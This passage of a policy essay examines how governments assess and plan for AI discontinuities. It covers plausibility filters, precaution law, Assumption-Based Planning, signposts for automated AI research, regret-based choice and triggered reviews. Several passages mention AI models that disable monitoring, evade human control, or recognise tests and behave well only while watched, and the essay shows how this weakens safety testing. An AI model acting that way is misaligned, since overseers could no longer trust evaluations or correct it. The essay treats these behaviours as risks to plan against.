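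Officials also worry about looking foolish. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the risk of autonomous AI systems that evade human control. According to the House of Lords Library, he first acknowledged "hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He then said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. A less senior official might have avoided the subject for fear of embarrassment.

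Courts can strike down rules that lack evidence. In 1980 the US Supreme Court rejected a strict workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, while one in a thousand might well be significant. The regulator had to find that the risk was significant, but did not have to prove it with scientific certainty. An agency that wanted to restrict AI under a similar law would have to defend a probability that experts dispute.

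European courts have allowed more precaution. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before anyone had proved that it endangered people. The judges held that authorities need not wait until a risk has fully materialised, but cannot act on a purely hypothetical one. Laboratory experiments in which models disable monitoring would probably help a government meet that test, but a superintelligence that exists only in a scenario might not.

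Critics reply that evidence of an unprecedented event may come only with the event itself. Bengio and colleagues, who take no side on policy, call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting is more dangerous when the harm can't be reversed. A regulator that underestimates biased hiring software can correct its mistake next year, after real but limited damage, but it might not get a second chance with a system that nobody could shut down.

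Testing may also fail in the case that matters most. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test catches 90% of dangerous models without ever failing a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

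(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

Now suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, about five times as high as before. An official who didn't know this would be far too reassured by a pass.

The critics' argument is weaker if smaller failures come first. The incidents of summer 2026 gave governments real evidence without a catastrophe, and British officials said they would use the lessons to decide whether security rules for autonomous AI needed strengthening. Aviation regulators learn from near misses similarly, but they can usually recover the flight data and talk to the crew. AI investigators may not have comparable evidence, and an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being inspected.

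## Which changes to the method would help?

Changes to the method can affect when officials judge plausibility, what they write down and how soon they look again, but they cannot provide evidence about something that has not happened yet. Most proposed changes fix only one step, and researchers have tested very few of them.

### Asking for surprises

The easiest proposal to adopt changes only one word. When participants in Intuitive Logics set the ends of each axis, Derbyshire would ask them for "surprising" outcomes instead of plausible ones. In the 2021 experiment, this widened the range, clearly for house prices and less clearly for deaths.

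A wider range isn't necessarily better. Participants had to consider house prices in August 2022, and prices rose about 14% in the year to that month, according to the Office for National Statistics. The average "probable" range went up to 16%, so it already covered the outcome. One year of house prices is little evidence about rare breaks, but nobody has yet shown that the new wording leads participants to include more of them.

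The "surprising" estimates also moved up more than down, perhaps because neither prices nor deaths can fall below zero. A team that uses the word "surprising" for AI should check the low end separately, since a long plateau would also surprise many people. Derbyshire also leaves open what happens in a group, where colleagues may talk a participant out of an extreme value.

### Stating what the assessors do not know

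Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, want to change official risk assessments, the last step at which an extreme case can disappear. They extend an existing framework so that assessors describe each risk with five components:

(C′, Q, K, UK, T)

C′ is the set of consequences the assessors can think of. Q expresses their uncertainty, usually as a probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it, K, is. The two additions are UK ("unknowledge"), the relevant things the assessors don't know, and T, how all of these may change over time.

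An invented example shows why a probability needs this company. Officials put two risks at 2%. One is a flood, and they have two centuries of river records. The other is an AI disaster: they see a 20% chance that the risk is 10% and an 80% chance that there is no risk at all. Then a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The chance that it is real rises to

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 71%

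and the risk rises from 2% to 7.1%, enough to lift its likelihood score in the National Risk Register from 3 to 4. One wet winter would hardly change the flood estimate. If the officials had published only "2%" for each, readers would have had no hint that one figure was much less stable.

Derbyshire and Aven's main example is Britain's decision not to impose a strict quarantine in February 2020. The decision depended partly on an estimate, drawn in part from Chinese data, of how many hospital patients would need intensive care. Italian data soon suggested that the estimate was too low. Derbyshire and Aven think that examining the unknowns explicitly might have led to an earlier lockdown. That is possible, but they are judging with hindsight and report no test of the framework. They also accept that filling in the new components will always be a matter of judgement.

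The main danger is that assessors will write "much remains unknown" under every risk, which is true but doesn't help. An entry is useful only if it names the missing fact and someone who might know it. For loss of control over AI, one such fact is how much research AI systems already do without supervision inside the leading companies.

### Leaving room for "other"

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested that a list of scenarios should include an "other" category, with an allowance for scenarios nobody has thought of. Derbyshire objects that admitting unknown outcomes exist doesn't stop them from surprising us. A minister also can't train staff or buy equipment for these scenarios until somebody works out what they are.

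People also tend to make the category too small, so adding the label is not enough. i2Insights' *What do you know?* gives the example of a driver who lists the reasons why a car might not start but forgets the empty tank, and so can't estimate the chance of that cause. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with lists of this kind. When they removed several causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far less than they should have.

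A record of past shocks can give a better estimate. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a formula for the chance that the next item in a series will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all items seen

If a government has recorded 40 major shocks, and ten of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 10/40, or 25%. This estimate assumes that shocks will keep arising as they did before, which AI could change. It also gives a probability for the "other" category without identifying the shocks in it, so it can justify keeping spare money and staff but not any specific plan.

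Derbyshire has since looked for ways to identify possibilities that risk assessments miss. In *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, Derbyshire (2026) borrows a technique from design research in which people change one attribute of a known fact and investigate whether the result could exist. Starting from "All known car tyres are made of rubber", they would investigate whether a tyre could be made of something else. An AI team could start from the fact that AI research has always needed human researchers, and investigate whether it could be done without them. In *Looking for a straw in a haystack*, Derbyshire and Aven (2026) propose connecting assessors who each see part of a problem. They argue that before September 2001, assessors had considered hijackings and suicide attacks but had not combined the two.

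Both papers use past disasters as examples, so the reader already knows which attribute to change or which ideas to combine. Assessors looking forward would face thousands of possible changes and combinations and need some filter to choose among them.

### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army, whose planners had used Taylor's cone, also paid for a method that starts from the other end. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report from the research organisation RAND, begin with an existing plan and look for what would make it fail. There are five steps:

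1. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out those whose failure would force a large change. Dewar later called these "load-bearing".
2. They work out which of them could fail within the time horizon.
3. They choose signposts, meaning events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening.
4. They define shaping actions, which make the failure less likely, or more likely if they would welcome it.
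5. They define hedging actions, which prepare for the failure.

Assumption-Based Planning mainly corrects the choice of scope and baseline. Participants consider a discontinuity because a plan depends on its not happening, so nobody has to propose and defend it as they would in an ordinary workshop. The method has no baseline scenario because, as Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains, a world in which every assumption holds is more likely to distract planners than to help them.

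The most important assumptions are often unwritten. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft Army doctrine, eight of which were implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important by their definition. One of these was that American long-range weapons would work.

Step 2 still has a plausibility filter, because planners count only events that are plausible within the horizon. RAND tried to loosen it by asking experts to imagine that they had slept for thirty years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before describing the Army's new role. This kept them from extending current trends, though all the participants worked at RAND or were officers posted there.

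The filter may do less harm here than in a scenario workshop. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners would not have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for this assumption to fail. But planners could have marked it as vulnerable for other reasons, such as that European governments might ask the troops to leave. Planners can therefore prepare for a consequence even if they don't expect the event that eventually causes it.

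Step 5 takes the most work because planners have to replan for a world in which the assumption has already failed. Experience in business suggests that three to six such worlds are manageable. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues normally examine only the ten single failures. They accept that this leaves out some failures that would be worse in combination.

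There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and they point to planners who found the method useful. INFORMS (2009) finds hardly any evidence that decision analysis, a related field, produces better results, as distinct from satisfied users.

Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, admits that prevented surprises are hard to count and offers cases instead. In late 2000, a manufacturer learned from the method that its plans assumed an endless boom, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987, the Army learned the same way that its doctrine depended on a lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to stress keeping that lead, and the United States kept it, so nobody can say whether the change averted a real danger or the warning was a false alarm.

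### One AI assumption, worked through

Suppose a government assumes until 2030 that AI speeds up AI research but does not automate it. A simple model shows why the difference matters. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 90%, ten times as fast. People limit the speed because they still do the rest. Once AI does all the work, only chips and the time experiments take limit it.

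At least three existing policies lean on this assumption:

| Policy | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Testers have time to finish before the next important model |
| California's threshold of 10^26 training operations | Better algorithms will not quickly make smaller training runs dangerous |
| Treating AI as a chronic risk in Britain | Officials have years to respond |

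The assumption could clearly fail, and the *AI 2027* forecasters expect it to do so in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their latest estimate is a 1.7-fold speed-up, which in the simple model implies that AI already does at least 1 − 1/1.7 = 41% of the work.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake. The government could use these two, with thresholds chosen here for illustration:

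- **Human hours per research project.** Each quarter, inspectors pick twenty typical projects at a leading company and count the hours people spent on them. The signpost is a median below 10% of the figure for comparable projects in 2024, two quarters running.
- **Computing power needed for a fixed level of capability.** The signpost is a 36-fold fall in twelve months, which is two years of progress in one if the normal rate is sixfold a year.

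The government needs inspectors to check the first signpost because companies may want to make the figure look better or hide it. Outsiders can estimate the second signpost from models that anyone can download, but those models are some months behind the best ones. Estimates of the normal rate differ widely, so the same team should use the same method each time. The amount of code per engineer would be a poor signpost because it overstates productivity.

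The government could try to slow the change by requiring a named person to review and approve every large training run that an AI system has designed. This would keep some human work in the process, but reviews take time, companies abroad may ignore the rule, and a tired reviewer may approve everything.

To prepare for failure, a government could pass a law that lets officials halt or restrict AI systems inside a company, and rehearse using that power. British MPs have found that this power is missing. To find other hedges, officials would assume that the failure will happen and describe the world that follows. British officials could start from Take-Off.

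Whether to act now depends on how much warning the signposts give. If they give six months' notice and a law takes eighteen months, the government has to start on the law before either signpost appears. It can wait for a signpost before setting up a duty rota that takes two months. Dewar and colleagues add that a hedge can undermine a shaping action, just as backing away from a wild animal can invite an attack. Companies that see a government preparing for automated research might conclude that the government has accepted it.

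### Policies that hold up in many futures

Planners can also postpone the plausibility judgement. In Robust Decision Making, which builds on Assumption-Based Planning, analysts use a computer model to test a policy under a great many combinations of conditions and find those in which it fails. They consider only afterwards whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

A study of the Port of Los Angeles, summarised in *Sample records for robust decision making*, applied this to flood defences. The researchers first worked out what future conditions would make it worthwhile to strengthen the port at its next upgrade, then checked whether sea-level projections made those conditions likely enough. They compared the results with a full probabilistic analysis, which led to similar investment advice. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the method leads to better decisions.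 The method also requires a computer model that can represent the break.

Simpler versions need no computer. One is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where a policy's regret in a given future is its extra loss compared with the best policy for that future. The table applies this rule to the invented losses used earlier for the OECD scenarios.

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Maximum regret |
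|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Modest plan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Full plan | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 20 |

The full plan wins, although a comparison of expected losses would favor it only if the chance of acceleration were above roughly a third. If the team had discarded "Accelerates", the maximum regrets would be 5, 2 and 20, and the modest plan would win. The rule doesn't use probabilities, but the choice of which futures to include can still determine the result, and including an absurd disaster can change it as easily as including a serious one.

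Yakov Ben Haim's info-gap theory starts from the outcomes a decision must achieve, as i2Insights' *Multidisciplinary perspectives on unknown unknowns* (2022) explains. If ministers required only that losses stay below 65, the modest plan would pass in all four scenarios. They could then save the cost of the full plan, but they would still have to justify setting the limit at 65.

### Wild cards as compulsory tests

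Officials usually publish wild cards and leave departments to decide whether to use them. A government could instead require departments to explain, in every major plan, how the plan would fare under a few set shocks. They would have to do this even if they thought the shocks unlikely, which would fix the last step, where decision-makers ignore a scenario they don't believe.

The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) recommends testing organisations this way, but does not recommend making the tests compulsory. It suggests that planners consider what they would regret not having done, and favour measures that make sense across several wild cards. It offers no evidence that organisations that do this cope better. It also describes how the exercise can fail: planners had surely considered a land war in Europe before 2022, yet defence reviews did not provide enough resources for one.

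Choosing which shocks to include would also act as a filter. The Strategist suggests five that it calls plausible, none of them an AI breakthrough: a solar flare, cheap fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, a synthetic biology accident and a chain of satellite collisions.

Banking regulators already run compulsory tests, but even a severe test scenario can involve the wrong kind of shock. In the main American test scenario of early 2023, interest rates fell. That March, Silicon Valley Bank, which was not in the test, failed after rates had risen. British planners made a similar mistake when they planned for influenza.

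### Keeping a list of discarded futures

A team could publish a table of the futures it drops, with the date, step and reason for each. "Implausible by 2030", "outside our scope" and "too disruptive to plan around" are different reasons, and the team needs to separate them so that readers can challenge them. A good last column would answer "What would change my mind?", a question suggested by Fabio Boschetti, whose work i2Insights also describes.

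A team using morphological analysis could publish a short list of the pairs of outcomes it ruled out, then check whether AGI still appears in any of the remaining combinations. If it doesn't, the team would have to say so and defend the exclusion. The British officials who deleted 19 of 32 combinations could have done this in an afternoon.

Nobody seems to have tested lists of rejected ideas, but they would let researchers count later how many real breaks a team had considered and rejected. The drawback is mostly political, as climate researchers found when they retired RCP8.5 and were attacked. Officials who expect similar attacks may stop raising odd ideas, and the filtering would again be hidden. Delaying publication by a year or two would reduce this risk, but it would also delay outsiders' corrections.

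### Updating when the evidence changes

Governments mostly revise scenarios and risk registers on a schedule or when staff have time. They could instead commit to reviewing them whenever a signpost passes its threshold. In June 2026 British officials described a minimum level of AI for 2030, but AI had passed that level in mathematics by December. A rule that called for a review if AI solved a famous open problem would have triggered one within months.

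Triggers can also go off by mistake. If random variation gives a monthly signpost a 5% chance of crossing its threshold, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Requiring two crossings in a row cuts this to about 3% if the errors are independent, but it adds a month's delay. A month is a fairly short delay when a law takes a year or more to pass, but it matters more if AI's abilities double every few months.

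Somebody also has to watch the signposts, and Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name the organisation, not necessarily their own, that will do it. A trigger can cover only a change that somebody has thought to measure, so a government would still need a review at a fixed date for everything else. Foresight teams do not appear to have compared triggered reviews with fixed-date ones. They could do so with fairly little effort by taking old scenario sets, choosing triggers from what people knew at the time, and checking how much earlier each triggered review would have come and how many would have been unnecessary.
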